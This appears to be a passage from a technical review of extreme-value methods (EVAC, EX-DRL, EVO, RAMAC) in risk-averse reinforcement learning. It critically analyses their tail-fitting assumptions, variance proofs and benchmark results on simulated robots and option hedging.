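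Step 4 needs a separate simulation for every policy parameter, which is impractical for neural networks. Pérez Mendoza and Godin avoid this by holding the threshold fixed and differentiating the method-of-moments estimate directly, which gives the gradient for all parameters at once. Under normal conditions in their hedging problem, the resulting policies behaved much like those trained on ordinary CVaR estimates, but they lost less in extreme scenarios at every training sample size tested. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that passing the goodness-of-fit test does not prove that the tail is exactly a GPD.

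### EVAC: a GPD inside the critic

POTPG needs complete episodes. EVAC (extreme valued actor-critic), by Somayaji NS and colleagues, instead uses the GPD in bootstrapping. It has a quantile critic and an actor that maximises the CVaR of the worst 5% of outcomes. Two more networks output the GPD's shape and scale for each state and action.

The threshold quantile η determines where the GPD takes over. EVAC negates rewards, so its quantile levels run from the best outcome to the worst, and the usual setting of η = 0.96 assigns the worst 4% to the GPD. One update works as follows:

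1. The agent records a reward and the next state, and the policy picks an action for that state.
2. With probability η, the algorithm samples the body of the next return distribution. It draws a random level between 0 and η and looks up the critic's quantile there.
3. With probability 1 − η, it samples the tail. It draws a shortfall from the GPD for the next state and action, and subtracts it from the return that the critic predicts at level η.
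4. It multiplies the sample by γ and adds the reward. The critic learns from these combined targets by quantile regression.
5. It draws quantiles beyond η from the critic and measures their distances from the quantile at η. The shape and scale networks then take a gradient step that makes these distances more likely under the GPD.
6. The actor changes its policy to improve the CVaR, which it calculates from the critic's quantiles.

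Step 5, the maximum-likelihood fit, uses batches of 128 transitions with 50 or 100 draws each (the paper gives both numbers). Somayaji NS and colleagues list its extra computation as a limitation, especially on small devices.

### What the critic has not registered

The fit in step 5 uses the critic's predictions of bad returns, not recorded returns. The conference slides for EVAC, also by Somayaji NS and colleagues, mention a fit to observed excesses, but the algorithm takes these values from the critic. If the critic predicts 10 at every level, all the distances are zero and the fitted tail contains only the value 10.

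The GPD cannot recover a penalty that the critic has not learned, and small errors in the critic do little to change this. Suppose the critic's lowest quantiles scatter slightly below 10, so that the fit gives σ = 0.1 and a heavy tail with ξ = 0.5. With η = 0.96, the predicted probability of a return 1,000 units lower is about 1.6 in a billion, while the true penalty rate is 0.005.

EVAC uses recorded penalties only through the reward in step 4, as an ordinary quantile critic does. In the running example, the episode ends after the risky action, so the target for that action is the recorded reward. The GPD affects only the targets for earlier states.

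Once the critic has learned part of the tail, the GPD can smooth the critic's noisy extreme quantiles and extend them to worse outcomes, though the extension may be inaccurate. The paper's convergence proof assumes that the tail component is the exact tail of the critic's distribution, so it does not cover errors from replacing that tail with a fitted GPD.

### The threshold test

Somayaji NS and colleagues tested two values of the threshold η on the HalfCheetah robot. The robot received a penalty of 50 on 5% of the steps on which it exceeded a speed limit. Raising η from 0.90 to 0.96 reduced the share of steps above the limit from 35.17% to 2.87% and increased the total reward from 947 to 1,502.

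They attribute the improvement to a closer match between the tail and the GPD, as the theorem suggests. But a higher η also leaves less of the distribution to the GPD, and as η approaches 1, EVAC turns into an ordinary quantile critic. The CVaR covers levels from 0.95 to 1, so the GPD supplies all the bootstrapped samples in that range at η = 0.90, but only four fifths at η = 0.96. Comparing the two thresholds therefore shows that a badly placed GPD may do harm, but it cannot show that the GPD itself helps.

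The difference is also uncertain. The paper reports three trained agents per setting in its tests of this kind, and the standard deviation at η = 0.90 was 23 percentage points. A Welch t-test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.14. The two thresholds rank in the opposite order by measured CVaR, which was 184 for the lower threshold and 157 for the higher one.

### EX-DRL: the same idea in option hedging

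Malekzadeh and colleagues use a similar construction in EX-DRL. Their critic learns from targets that combine its own quantiles for the best 95% of outcomes with a GPD for the worst 5%. They fit the GPD by maximum likelihood to the critic's quantiles beyond the threshold, so this GPD has the same limitation as EVAC's.

The network can output only shape parameters between 0 and 1. The upper limit keeps the CVaR finite. The lower limit forces a heavy tail, even though the simulated stock price is log-normal, so losses driven by it should have a limiting shape of 0. An agent that assumes a tail heavier than the real one will tend to be too cautious.

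The training loss may have the same effect. It averages the errors separately for tail and body samples, then adds the two averages, which gives the tail half of the total weight instead of 5%. If the code follows this formula, the atom at the 5% level moves towards the 0.5% quantile of the target distribution. Some of the agent's caution could then come from the weighting rather than the GPD.

In the experiments, a trading desk receives an average of one client order a day, each for options on 100 shares, and pays transaction costs of 1% when it hedges. The baseline is QR-D4PG, an actor-critic with an ordinary quantile critic. The table shows results in the simulated market with 50% annual volatility. Each agent maximised the measure in the first column. The tail result is the 5% quantile of profit for the first two rows and the 1% quantile for the others.

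| Objective | Mean, EX-DRL | Mean, QR-D4PG | Tail result, EX-DRL | Tail result, QR-D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 5% | −4.67 | −5.10 | −9.51 | −9.86 |
| CVaR at 5% | −5.07 | −5.22 | −9.68 | −10.66 |
| VaR at 1% | −5.00 | −5.08 | −12.66 | −14.47 |
| CVaR at 1% | −5.35 | −5.25 | −13.00 | −14.58 |

EX-DRL had the better tail result in every row, and the gap was widest at the 1% level. Each evaluation used 5,000 test scenarios, so about 50 lie below the 1% quantile. Malekzadeh and colleagues chose the 95% share for the body from four candidates because it did best across several test scenarios, which may make the results look better than they are. At low and medium volatility the two agents performed about equally, and QR-D4PG was slightly ahead at 10% and 40%. Malekzadeh and colleagues think a separate threshold for each volatility would remove those exceptions.

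### Penalties of a fixed size

The theorem suits market losses, which vary continuously, but not the risky action, whose return is either −990 or 10. The worst return in a large sample is almost certainly −990, and shifting or rescaling a single value cannot produce a spread-out limit, so the condition fails. A more extreme threshold does not help, because for any u between −990 and 10 all shortfalls are equal. A GPD spreads its probability over a range, so the largest gap between its cumulative distribution function and that of the shortfalls is always at least one half.

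Fitting a GPD anyway shows the consequences. Suppose the critic has learned the risky action perfectly and η = 0.96. The threshold is then a return of 10, and seven eighths of the outcomes in the tail are at distance 0 from it, while one eighth are at distance 1,000. Maximum likelihood has no solution, because for any shape above 1/7 the likelihood grows without limit as the scale shrinks to zero. The method of moments gives ξ = 0.43 and σ = 71, with the following results.

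| Worst share α | Correct CVaR | CVaR from the fitted GPD |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | −115 | −115 |
| 0.5% | −990 | −534 |
| 0.01% | −990 | −3,626 |

The fit preserves the average of the tail, but it underestimates the catastrophe's severity by about half at the level where the catastrophe occurs, and it predicts impossible losses further into the tail.

The problem is less severe in longer tasks, where returns take many different values because discounting makes later penalties count for less and an episode may contain several penalties. But the returns still have a lower limit. With γ = 0.99, penalties of 50 on every step would subtract at most 5,000 in total. A positive shape parameter implies a tail with no limit, so it can only be an approximation.

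Random severity can satisfy the condition, but the rarity of catastrophes still makes the tail hard to fit. If bad returns cluster around −990 and make up 0.5% of outcomes, a threshold at the worst 4% lies among the ordinary returns, so most of the shortfalls come from ordinary variation. A threshold inside the cluster would leave only catastrophic returns, but an agent can fit a GPD there only after it has recorded a fair number of catastrophes.

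Somayaji NS and colleagues also tried penalties of random size in two tasks, setting each penalty to the absolute value of a normally distributed number. These penalties suit the theorem better, but they were not rare because they applied at every step in the penalised region. EVAC again entered the region least often in both tasks, but in HalfCheetah it had the lowest, and therefore worst, CVaR of the four agents, at 116 compared with 210 for DSAC.

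### The variance proof

The main theoretical claim for EVAC is that the GPD reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates. Somayaji NS and colleagues consider a level η + t, where t is the distance in quantile level beyond the threshold. They apply the standard variance formula for sample quantiles twice. The first application is to the quantile of the whole distribution at level η + t. The second is to the equivalent quantile of the GPD, at level t/(1 − η), to which they add the threshold. The density terms cancel, and the ratio of the two variances is

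GPD variance / ordinary variance = t/(η + t).

For η = 0.96 and t = 0.03, the ratio is 0.03, which looks like a 33-fold improvement. But the comparison gives both estimators the same number of samples. The ordinary estimator uses N returns from the whole distribution, and the GPD estimator uses N returns that all lie beyond the threshold. To collect that many, an agent would need 25 times as many returns. If both methods start from the same returns, only 4% of them count towards the GPD, and the ratio becomes

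t / ((η + t)(1 − η)) = 0.03/(0.99 × 0.04) ≈ 0.76.

The remaining advantage comes from treating the threshold as known, but in practice the agent must estimate it from the same data. Suppose it has 10,000 returns, sorted from best to worst. The threshold is the 9,600th, which leaves 400 beyond it. The quantile at level t/(1 − η) = 0.75 of those 400 is the 300th, or the 9,900th return overall. An ordinary estimate of the 0.99 quantile uses the same return, so the two estimates are identical and the ratio is 1.

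Any real gain must come from the parametric form, which the proof does not use. A GPD fit uses all 400 shortfalls to estimate two parameters, then calculates the quantile from them. The last row of the table uses the standard large-sample variance of maximum-likelihood GPD fits, applied to an exponential tail, with the threshold estimated from the same returns.

| Comparison at η = 0.96, t = 0.03 | Variance relative to the ordinary estimate |
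|---|---|
| As in the proof | 0.03 |
| Counting only returns beyond the threshold | 0.76 |
| Also estimating the threshold | 1.00 |
| Fitting both GPD parameters | 0.77 |

The gain increases further into the tail. Under the same assumptions, the variance is 39% lower at level 0.9975, which corresponds to the lowest of 200 atoms, and 55% lower at level 0.9999. These reductions are useful but far smaller than 33-fold. They also require recorded returns, whereas EVAC fits the outputs of a critic that has already learned from the data, which can reduce noise but cannot add observations.

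A parametric fit is biased when the assumed form is wrong. In the fixed-size example, the fitted CVaR at 0.5% is −534 instead of −990 even though the critic's distribution is perfect, so more data would not correct the error.

### EVO: the same theorem for safety constraints

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a corresponding theorem for their algorithm EVO. The ratio of the two variances is ν/(μ + ν), where μ is the threshold's quantile level and ν is the distance beyond it. The theorem has the same gap, because both variance formulas divide by the same N and neither includes error in the threshold.

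EVO places its threshold at the mean, where the correction removes nearly all of the claimed gain. If half of all outcomes lie beyond the threshold, the theorem gives a ratio of 0.49 at level 0.99. Counting only those outcomes raises the ratio to 0.99. The mean is also far from the extreme region that the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes.

The algorithm itself addresses a different problem from EVAC's. It receives costs separately from rewards, and has to maximise reward while the total cost of an episode stays within a limit. A common approach is to limit the mean cost, which still allows many individual episodes to exceed the limit. EVO adds a safety margin:

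mean cost + a quantile of the GPD ≤ limit.

EVO fits the GPD by maximum likelihood to recorded episode costs that exceed the mean, so the critic's errors on rare outcomes do not affect this step. During training, the quantile level in the margin rises while the mean cost exceeds the limit and falls while the mean cost is below it. If the level reaches zero, the margin disappears and EVO limits only the mean. The paper's guarantee of zero violations likewise concerns the expected cost of each new policy and does not cover every episode.

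EVO enlarges its sample with costs recorded under older policies. To correct for the change of policy, it multiplies each cost by the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This correction can preserve the mean, but it distorts the tail. Suppose every episode costs 20, and the ratio is 2 for one action and 0.5 for another. EVO then fits the GPD to costs of 40 and 10, which never occur. In the experiments, removing the older samples made the fit more variable, which supports the claim that they reduce variance, but the experiments did not measure the bias.

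EVO also uses the older samples for replay. It fits a second GPD to unusually high rewards and replays transitions more often if they are extreme under either distribution. Performance fell when Gao and colleagues removed this priority. When they replaced the GPD margin with a constant one, costs stayed within the limit but the reward fell.

The main experiments covered eight simulated navigation and speed-control tasks, with 10 million training steps, six runs per method and a cost limit of 25. The baselines were CPO, which limits the mean cost; WCSAC, which assumes normally distributed costs; and Saute and Simmer, which add safety information to the state. Gao and colleagues scored each method by dividing its average return by the sum of its violation rate and a small constant. EVO had the highest score in seven tasks and was 0.001 behind Saute in the eighth. Its lead ranged from 0.002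 in one speed task to 0.083 in one navigation task (0.275 against 0.192).

EVO stayed within the limit in one navigation task with as few as 10 samples for fitting the GPD, and in another it did so consistently with more than 20. But 20 samples are very few for estimating a tail. Even if all 20 lie beyond the threshold, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.22 when the true shape is 0. Training took about half an hour longer than CPO's eleven and a half hours, and the GPD fit accounted for less than ten seconds of the difference.

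Such a rough fit may be enough for EVO, which needs only a reasonable margin above the mean. The fitted GPD matched the recorded costs better than a normal distribution did, although Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme values differ little from ordinary ones. The costs were also frequent. In the speed tasks, every step above the speed limit costs 1, so an agent quickly learns which behaviour incurs them. If a penalty occurred on only one visit in 200, an agent would have about one example in 200 episodes from which to estimate the tail.

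## Experiments that vary the penalty frequency

If quantile critics fail because penalties are rare, agents should enter dangerous states more often as the penalty rate falls. Most experiments keep that rate fixed. The main exception is the paper on EVAC, the actor-critic that uses a GPD for the tail of its predicted returns. Somayaji NS and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in 2023 and published a journal version in 2024. The benchmark results below come from the preprint.

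### Random penalties for simulated robots

Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) introduced random penalties to these tasks in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used three simulated robots: the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged walker Walker2d. The original tasks are deterministic, so a risk-averse agent has no risk to avoid. In the modified version, HalfCheetah received a penalty of 70 with probability 0.1 on each step above a speed limit, to represent a rare breakdown of the robot. Hopper and Walker2d received random penalties for leaning too far.

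EVAC's tasks use the same kind of reward:

r(s, a) = R(s, a) + L × 1[x > c] × B

Here R is the original reward, x is a speed or an angle, c is the limit on x, and L is the penalty, a negative number. B is drawn again at every step and equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments with these robots, p was 5%.

| Robot | Monitored quantity x | Limit c | Penalty L |
|---|---|---|---|
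| HalfCheetah | Forward speed | 2.5 | −50 |
| Hopper | Angle of the body | 0.03 | −50 |
| Walker2d | Angle of the body | 0.2 | −30 |

Two further tasks come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems. A robot has to reach a goal, and each step inside a circular hazard brings a penalty with probability p. In scenario A, one large hazard lies on the straight line to the goal, and p is 5%. Scenario B has several smaller hazards near the goal, and p is 3%. The layout and the penalty rate both change, so comparing the two scenarios does not isolate the effect of rarity.

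The experiments compared EVAC with RAAC-DDPG, RAAC-TD3 and a single-critic version of DSAC, all with quantile critics of the same architecture. RAAC-DDPG and RAAC-TD3 are versions of O-RAAC, the offline risk-averse actor-critic of Urpí and colleagues, without the component that keeps it close to its recorded data. TD3 was developed from DDPG.

The agents trained for 100,000 steps with the three robots and 70,000 in Safety Gym, which is short for such tasks. The Safety Gym training curves in *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) run to about 4 million steps. After brief training, the results depend on how quickly an agent learns as well as on what it would eventually learn.

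Each trained agent then ran one episode of at most 1,000 steps. The main measure was percentage failure, the share of steps the agent spent beyond the limit or inside a hazard, whether or not it received a penalty. Somayaji NS and colleagues report training five agents per method in the main experiments and three in the supplementary ones. The Safety Gym results probably also come from three agents, because an average episode length such as 197.67 steps is possible with three whole numbers but not with five.

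### Results at fixed penalty rates

EVAC had the lowest percentage failure in all five tasks. The table shows the mean and standard deviation across trained agents.

| Task | RAAC-DDPG | RAAC-TD3 | DSAC | EVAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 16.6 ± 4.4 | 41.3 ± 16.6 | 27.4 ± 16.7 | 2.9 ± 1.3 |
| Hopper | 56.2 ± 9.0 | 11.1 ± 1.5 | 50.5 ± 12.4 | 3.7 ± 3.1 |
| Walker2d | 18.9 ± 11.5 | 14.8 ± 5.8 | 20.2 ± 4.1 | 3.0 ± 0.6 |
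| Safety Gym A | 18.3 ± 4.0 | 12.1 ± 5.9 | 10.9 ± 3.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Safety Gym B | 20.2 ± 14.7 | 22.3 ± 9.9 | 12.9 ± 3.4 | 2.6 ± 3.7 |

Most of these gaps are large compared with the spread between agents, but the two RAAC agents also differ widely. In Hopper, RAAC-DDPG spent 56% of its steps beyond the limit and RAAC-TD3 only 11%. That gap of 45 percentage points is six times the gap between RAAC-TD3 and EVAC. How the agents represent the tail cannot explain it, because both learn quantiles by regression and maximise CVaR.

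The cost of EVAC's caution varied from task to task.

| Average total reward | RAAC-DDPG | RAAC-TD3 | DSAC | EVAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 638 | 837 | 1,522 | 1,502 |
| Hopper | 272 | 308 | 374 | 257 |
| Walker2d | 190 | 273 | 588 | 173 |
| Safety Gym A | 4.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Safety Gym B | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

In HalfCheetah, EVAC matched DSAC's reward with about a tenth as many failures, and in Safety Gym it earned the highest reward. In scenario A, its route averaged 254 steps, compared with 198 to 220 for the others. In Hopper and Walker2d, it earned the lowest reward of the four agents, so some of its advantage there could come from general caution. When EVAC's Walker2d leaned beyond the limit, it exceeded it by 0.41 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the others.

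### Penalty rates of 3%, 5% and 10%

To test the effect of rarity, Somayaji NS and colleagues trained EVAC and RAAC-TD3 in HalfCheetah at three penalty rates. The last two columns of the table give the expected number of penalties in a 1,000-step episode (steps × percentage failure × penalty rate).

| Penalty rate | RAAC-TD3 failure (%) | EVAC failure (%) | RAAC-TD3 penalties | EVAC penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
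| 3% | 30.2 ± 12.2 | 6.4 ± 5.0 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 41.3 ± 16.6 | 2.9 ± 1.3 | 20.7 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 14.0 ± 5.6 | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 14.0 | 1.1 |

The baseline, RAAC-TD3, failed least at a penalty frequency of 10%, as expected, but it failed more at 5% than at 3%. The difference between 5% and 3% could easily be noise. Assuming three agents at each frequency, a Welch t-test gives a p-value of about 0.4 for that difference and about 0.13 for the difference between 3% and 10%. EVAC's failure rate rose steadily as penalties became rarer, from 1.1% to 6.4%, but the p-value for the difference between those extremes is about 0.2.

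The supplementary experiments used three agents per setting, but the 5% results are identical to those in the main experiment, which used five. The rates may therefore be based on different numbers of agents.

EVAC failed less often than RAAC-TD3 at every penalty rate, and the paper cites EVAC's low failure rate at 3% as support for the method. But if the GPD helped mainly with rare events, EVAC's advantage should grow as penalties become rarer. RAAC-TD3 failed about 13 times as often as EVAC at 10%, 14 times as often at 5%, and only 5 times as often at 3%. With so few agents, these ratios are imprecise, but they don't show EVAC's advantage growing.

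Making the penalty rarer also made the average penalty for speeding smaller. Because each penalty stayed at −50, a step above the limit reduced reward by an average of 5 at the 10% rate but only 1.5 at the 3% rate, which gives any sensible agent less reason to slow down. To isolate the effect of rarity, the penalty would have to grow as its probability shrank. For example, −500 at a rate of 0.5% reduces reward by the same average of 2.5 per step as −50 at 5%.

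In their conference slides, Somayaji NS and colleagues describe another HalfCheetah comparison, between penalty rates of 15%, which they call moderate, and 5%, which they call extreme. At 15%, an agent above the limit is penalized about every seven steps. The researchers list percentage failure and the variance of CVaR as the measures and conclude that EVAC reduces variance, but the slides contain no figures.

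The paper's opening simulation summed penalties over 50 steps and included penalty rates of 0.5% and 1%, but no agent trained at a rate below 3%. At 3%, only 22% of the 50-step sums contain no penalty, compared with 78% at 0.5%.

### How rare a 5% penalty is

The 5% penalty rate applies to every step, and a return covers many steps, so the chance that a return includes at least one penalty is higher than 5%. The calculations in this part use the published settings but do not appear in the paper.

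A penalty that is rare on each step becomes almost certain over an episode. If HalfCheetah stays above the speed limit for 100 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of a penalty, its chance of avoiding every penalty is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and it incurs five penalties on average. A real robot would stop after breaking, but the simulated one keeps running and can "break" again on the next step.

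The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. For an agent that always stays above the limit, the discounted penalties add up to 250 on average, with a median of about 245 and a standard deviation of about 77. The penalties therefore lower the whole return distribution, and a critic that predicted only the mean would also capture most of the loss.

Agents that cross the limit less often incur fewer penalties, but the penalties are still not rare. At its measured failure rate, EVAC spends about 29 steps of a HalfCheetah episode above the limit and incurs at least one penalty in roughly three episodes out of four. In scenario A of Safety Gym, DSAC spends about 24 steps in the hazard and has about a 71% chance of at least one penalty.

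A risk-neutral agent should often avoid these penalties too. HalfCheetah's original reward is roughly its forward speed minus a small term for effort, so an agent running just below the speed limit receives about 2.5 per step. At a 5% penalty rate, exceeding the limit lowers the reward by an average of 2.5 per step, so running faster increases the expected reward only at speeds above about 5.

| Penalty rate per step | Chance of no penalty in 100 steps above the limit | Average cost per step | Speed at which speeding breaks even |
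|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 5 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3% | 4.8% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.05% | 95% | 0.025 | 2.525 |

At the 5% rate, RAAC-TD3 exceeded the limit by an average of 0.52, so it typically ran at about 3 when speeding. This gained it about half a unit of reward per step and lost it an average of 2.5. RAAC-DDPG and DSAC exceeded the limit by only about 0.3. Some crossings may be unavoidable, because a runner's speed varies within each stride, but a critic that estimated the mean accurately would have discouraged most of this speeding. Much of the baselines' failure may therefore have little to do with the tail.

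Penalties were not scarce in the training data either. An agent that spent a fifth of its 100,000 training steps above the limit would incur about 1,000 penalties at a 5% rate and 600 at 3%. In their revised abstract, Somayaji NS and colleagues attribute the weakness of existing methods to high-variance estimates from scarce data. A thousand penalties are enough to estimate a single penalty rate to within about 3% of its true value, although here they are spread over many states and actions, and the critic has to generalise between them.

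Twenty atoms can represent an event with a probability of 5%, so the number of atoms is not an obstacle either. For a penalty to affect only 5% of returns over 100 steps above the limit, its probability would have to be about one in 2,000 per step, a hundred times lower than in the main experiments. At that rate, a penalty of −50 would have almost no effect on the average return, and even an agent maximising CVaR at 5% would lose only about 50 in its worst cases, so the penalty would have to be far larger to count as a catastrophe.

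### CVaR from the critic instead of from episodes

The paper reports a CVaR for every agent, with higher values expected to indicate better risk aversion. It defines CVaR as an average of the critic's own predicted quantiles, so a critic that missed the penalties would produce a high CVaR. Urpí and colleagues instead calculated CVaR from the returns of whole episodes, which an overoptimistic critic cannot inflate.

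A rough check suggests that the difference matters. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return from a steady reward is 100 times the reward per step. Dividing the total reward of a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode by 10 therefore estimates the mean discounted return.

| HalfCheetah agent | Total reward | Estimated mean discounted return | Reported CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC-DDPG | 638 | 64 | 135 |
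| RAAC-TD3 | 837 | 84 | 130 |
| DSAC | 1,522 | 152 | 148 |
| EVAC | 1,502 | 150 | 157 |

The mean of the worst 5% of returns cannot exceed the mean of all returns, yet the reported CVaR is higher than the mean return for three of the four agents. For EVAC, the excess is small enough to come from the approximation, since rewards are not perfectly steady. For the two RAAC agents, it is far too large for that. Their critics apparently predicted worst-case returns much higher than the actual average return.

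The same check helps explain the odd result of the threshold test, in which the EVAC agents that sped more often had the higher CVaR. Their CVaR was 184, while their total reward implies a mean discounted return of about 95. The CVaR figures are therefore evidence of errors in the critics, but they cannot show which agent had better worst-case returns. Percentage failure and total reward are better guides because they come from the agents' actual behaviour.

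### The fit to simulated returns

Somayaji NS and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions with simulated returns. They started every episode from the same state, followed each agent's final policy, and recorded the discounted sum of rewards. They measured the 1-Wasserstein distance between the predicted and simulated distributions, which is the average gap between their quantiles.

| Robot | RAAC-DDPG | RAAC-TD3 | DSAC | EVAC |
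|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 55.1 | 57.7 | 37.6 | 14.9 |
| Hopper | 38.2 | 28.8 | 86.9 | 0.6 |
| Walker2d | 42.7 | 22.0 | 47.4 | 3.3 |

EVAC's predictions were clearly the closest. The paper attributes this to better modelling of the tail, but this measure weights all quantile levels equally. If RAAC-TD3's error in HalfCheetah were all in the worst 5% of outcomes, its predictions for those quantiles would have to be off by about 1,150 on average. Even constant speeding would lower the mean return by only 250, so the error must lie largely outside that 5%.

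Each critic also had to predict a different return distribution, because each evaluated its own policy. EVAC's returns in Hopper clustered around 129 to 130, with hardly any tail. An agent that avoids penalties has more predictable returns, so EVAC's good fit may partly result from its safe behaviour rather than cause it. Testing all four critics on one shared policy would separate the two explanations.

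DSAC may be at a further disadvantage, because its critic's predictions include the entropy bonus and the simulated returns contain only rewards.

### A stricter CVaR level

In another HalfCheetah experiment, the agents maximised CVaR at 1% instead of 5%, with the penalty rate still at 5%.

| Agent | Failure (%), CVaR at 5% | Failure (%), CVaR at 1% | Reward, CVaR at 5% | Reward, CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
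| RAAC-DDPG | 16.6 ± 4.4 | 47.1 ± 17.6 | 638 | 677 |
| RAAC-TD3 | 41.3 ± 16.6 | 30.5 ± 5.0 | 837 | 361 |
| DSAC | 27.4 ± 16.7 | 35.7 ± 40.4 | 1,522 | 1,089 |
| EVAC | 2.9 ± 1.3 | 1.0 ± 1.3 | 1,502 | 873 |

The stricter level did not make the baselines reliably safer. RAAC-DDPG's failures nearly tripled, RAAC-TD3's fell by a quarter, and DSAC's results varied too much between agents to interpret. Somayaji NS and colleagues conclude that quantile methods may not model the tail well enough to benefit from a stricter objective. One would expect these results if the critics had missed the penalties.

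But even a perfect critic would have gained little from the change. For an agent that always stays above the limit, the discounted penalties average roughly 430 in the worst 5% of cases and 490 in the worst 1%. Both figures are far more than the agent could earn by running slightly faster, so either objective should keep it below the limit. EVAC did become more cautious, but its failure rate had little room to fall, and it lost 42% of its reward.

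### Penalties on every step

The most direct comparison between rare and frequent penalties comes from the supplementary experiment, which applied a small penalty of random size on every step beyond the limit. If the stated spread of 0.5 is a standard deviation, the average penalty was about 0.4 per step in Hopper and 0.8 in HalfCheetah, where the penalties were doubled. The average in the main experiments was 2.5.

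| Robot and agent | Failure (%) with −50 on 5% of steps | Failure (%) with a small penalty on every step |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RAAC-DDPG | 16.6 ± 4.4 | 1.7 ± 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah, RAAC-TD3 | 41.3 ± 16.6 | 48.6 ± 28.1 |
| HalfCheetah, DSAC | 27.4 ± 16.7 | 12.2 ± 5.0 |
| HalfCheetah, EVAC | 2.9 ± 1.3 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Hopper, RAAC-DDPG | 56.2 ± 9.0 | 27.7 ± 8.3 |
| Hopper, RAAC-TD3 | 11.1 ± 1.5 | 56.9 ± 18.4 |
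| Hopper, DSAC | 50.5 ± 12.4 | 17.4 ± 12.9 |
| Hopper, EVAC | 3.7 ± 3.1 | 2.3 ± 2.1 |

RAAC-DDPG and DSAC failed less often with both robots, even though the average penalty for breaking the limit had become much smaller. This is the paper's best evidence that quantile critics handle frequent small penalties better than occasional large ones. In HalfCheetah, RAAC-DDPG came close to EVAC's failure rate and earned about 360 more reward.

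The experiment changed the size of the penalties as well as their frequency, and size alone could explain the improvement. A quantile critic's updates are bounded, so it learns a loss of about 1 much faster than a loss of 50. With only 100,000 training steps, an agent facing the large penalty may not have finished learning.

RAAC-TD3 failed more often with both robots, although rare events could no longer mislead it. For HalfCheetah, the increase is within the noise, and speeding was not clearly a mistake, because exceeding the limit by 0.7 on average earned RAAC-TD3 almost as much reward as the average penalty of 0.8 took away. In Hopper, where failures rose from 11% to 57%, the smaller penalty may also have made leaning worthwhile. Percentage failure is therefore a limited measure of a critic, because it counts every crossing equally, including those that a well-informed agent would choose.

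### Later experiments with random penalties

In *RAMAC*, Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025) used the same three robots to test risk-averse agents that learn from recorded data. Their method combines an implicit quantile critic with a policy that turns random noise into an action over several steps, which lets the policy represent several distinct ways of acting in one state. One version, RADAC, uses a diffusion model, and another, RAFMAC, uses a related technique called flow matching. The policy maximises CVaR at 10% while staying close to the recorded actions.

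In HalfCheetah, each step above the speed limit had a 5% chance of incurring a penalty of 70. In Hopper and Walker2d, leaning past a set limit had a 10% chance of incurring penalties of 50 and 30 respectively, and leaning twice that far ended the episode. These probabilities stayed fixed, so the experiments do not show how performance changes as penalties become rarer.

Fukazawa and colleagues measured CVaR from the returns of 50 episodes, ten for each of five trained agents, so the result depends on only the worst few episodes. The table compares RADAC with O-RAAC and FlowQL, a risk-neutral method that also uses flow matching. The two datasets for each robot mix recordings of different quality.

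| Robot and dataset | CVaR at 10%, O-RAAC | CVaR at 10%, FlowQL | CVaR at 10%, RADAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 743 | 754 | 805 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −34 | 225 | 279 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 375 | −9 | −167 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | −129 | −62 | −8 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 359 | 468 | 573 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | −204 | 5 | 145 |

RADAC did best of the three in five tasks, though several differences are smaller than their standard errors. FlowQL also had a higher CVaR than O-RAAC in five tasks, even though it maximises only the mean. When penalties are frequent, a generally better policy can improve the worst outcomes without treating the tail specially. HalfCheetah loses an average of 3.5 per step above the limit in these tasks, so a risk-neutral agent also has good reason to slow down.

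In some settings, Fukazawa and colleagues also clipped the returns in the critic's training targets to between −300 and 300, or between −150 and 150, to reduce the influence of rare outliers. Clipping stabilises training, but it prevents the critic from learning how severe a catastrophe is if its return is far below the lower limit.

A simpler experiment in the same paper does separate the mean from the tail. The agent chooses a point on a plane, receives one reward, and the episode ends. Points near the centre give a reward of about 5. Points on a surrounding ring give about 9, but with a 5% chance of a penalty of 40. Because each episode has only one step, the penalty affects exactly 5% of returns from the ring. The ring has the higher mean, about 7, but its CVaR at 10% is about −11, compared with about 4.5 for the centre.

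The dataset contained 10,000 choices, about 8,000 of them on the ring, with roughly 400 penalties. RADAC moved almost all of its choices to the centre by the end of training, while FlowQL and another risk-neutral method favoured the ring. RAFMAC made the ring thinner but did not leave it completely. This shows that a quantile critic can guide an agent away from a real tail risk when it has enough examples.

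McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in a maze that also applies its risk once per episode, and they varied the probability of that risk. WCSAC found the safe path less often when the guard was rarer, which is consistent with rarer penalties being harder to learn from. However, the difference between its two success rates is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37).
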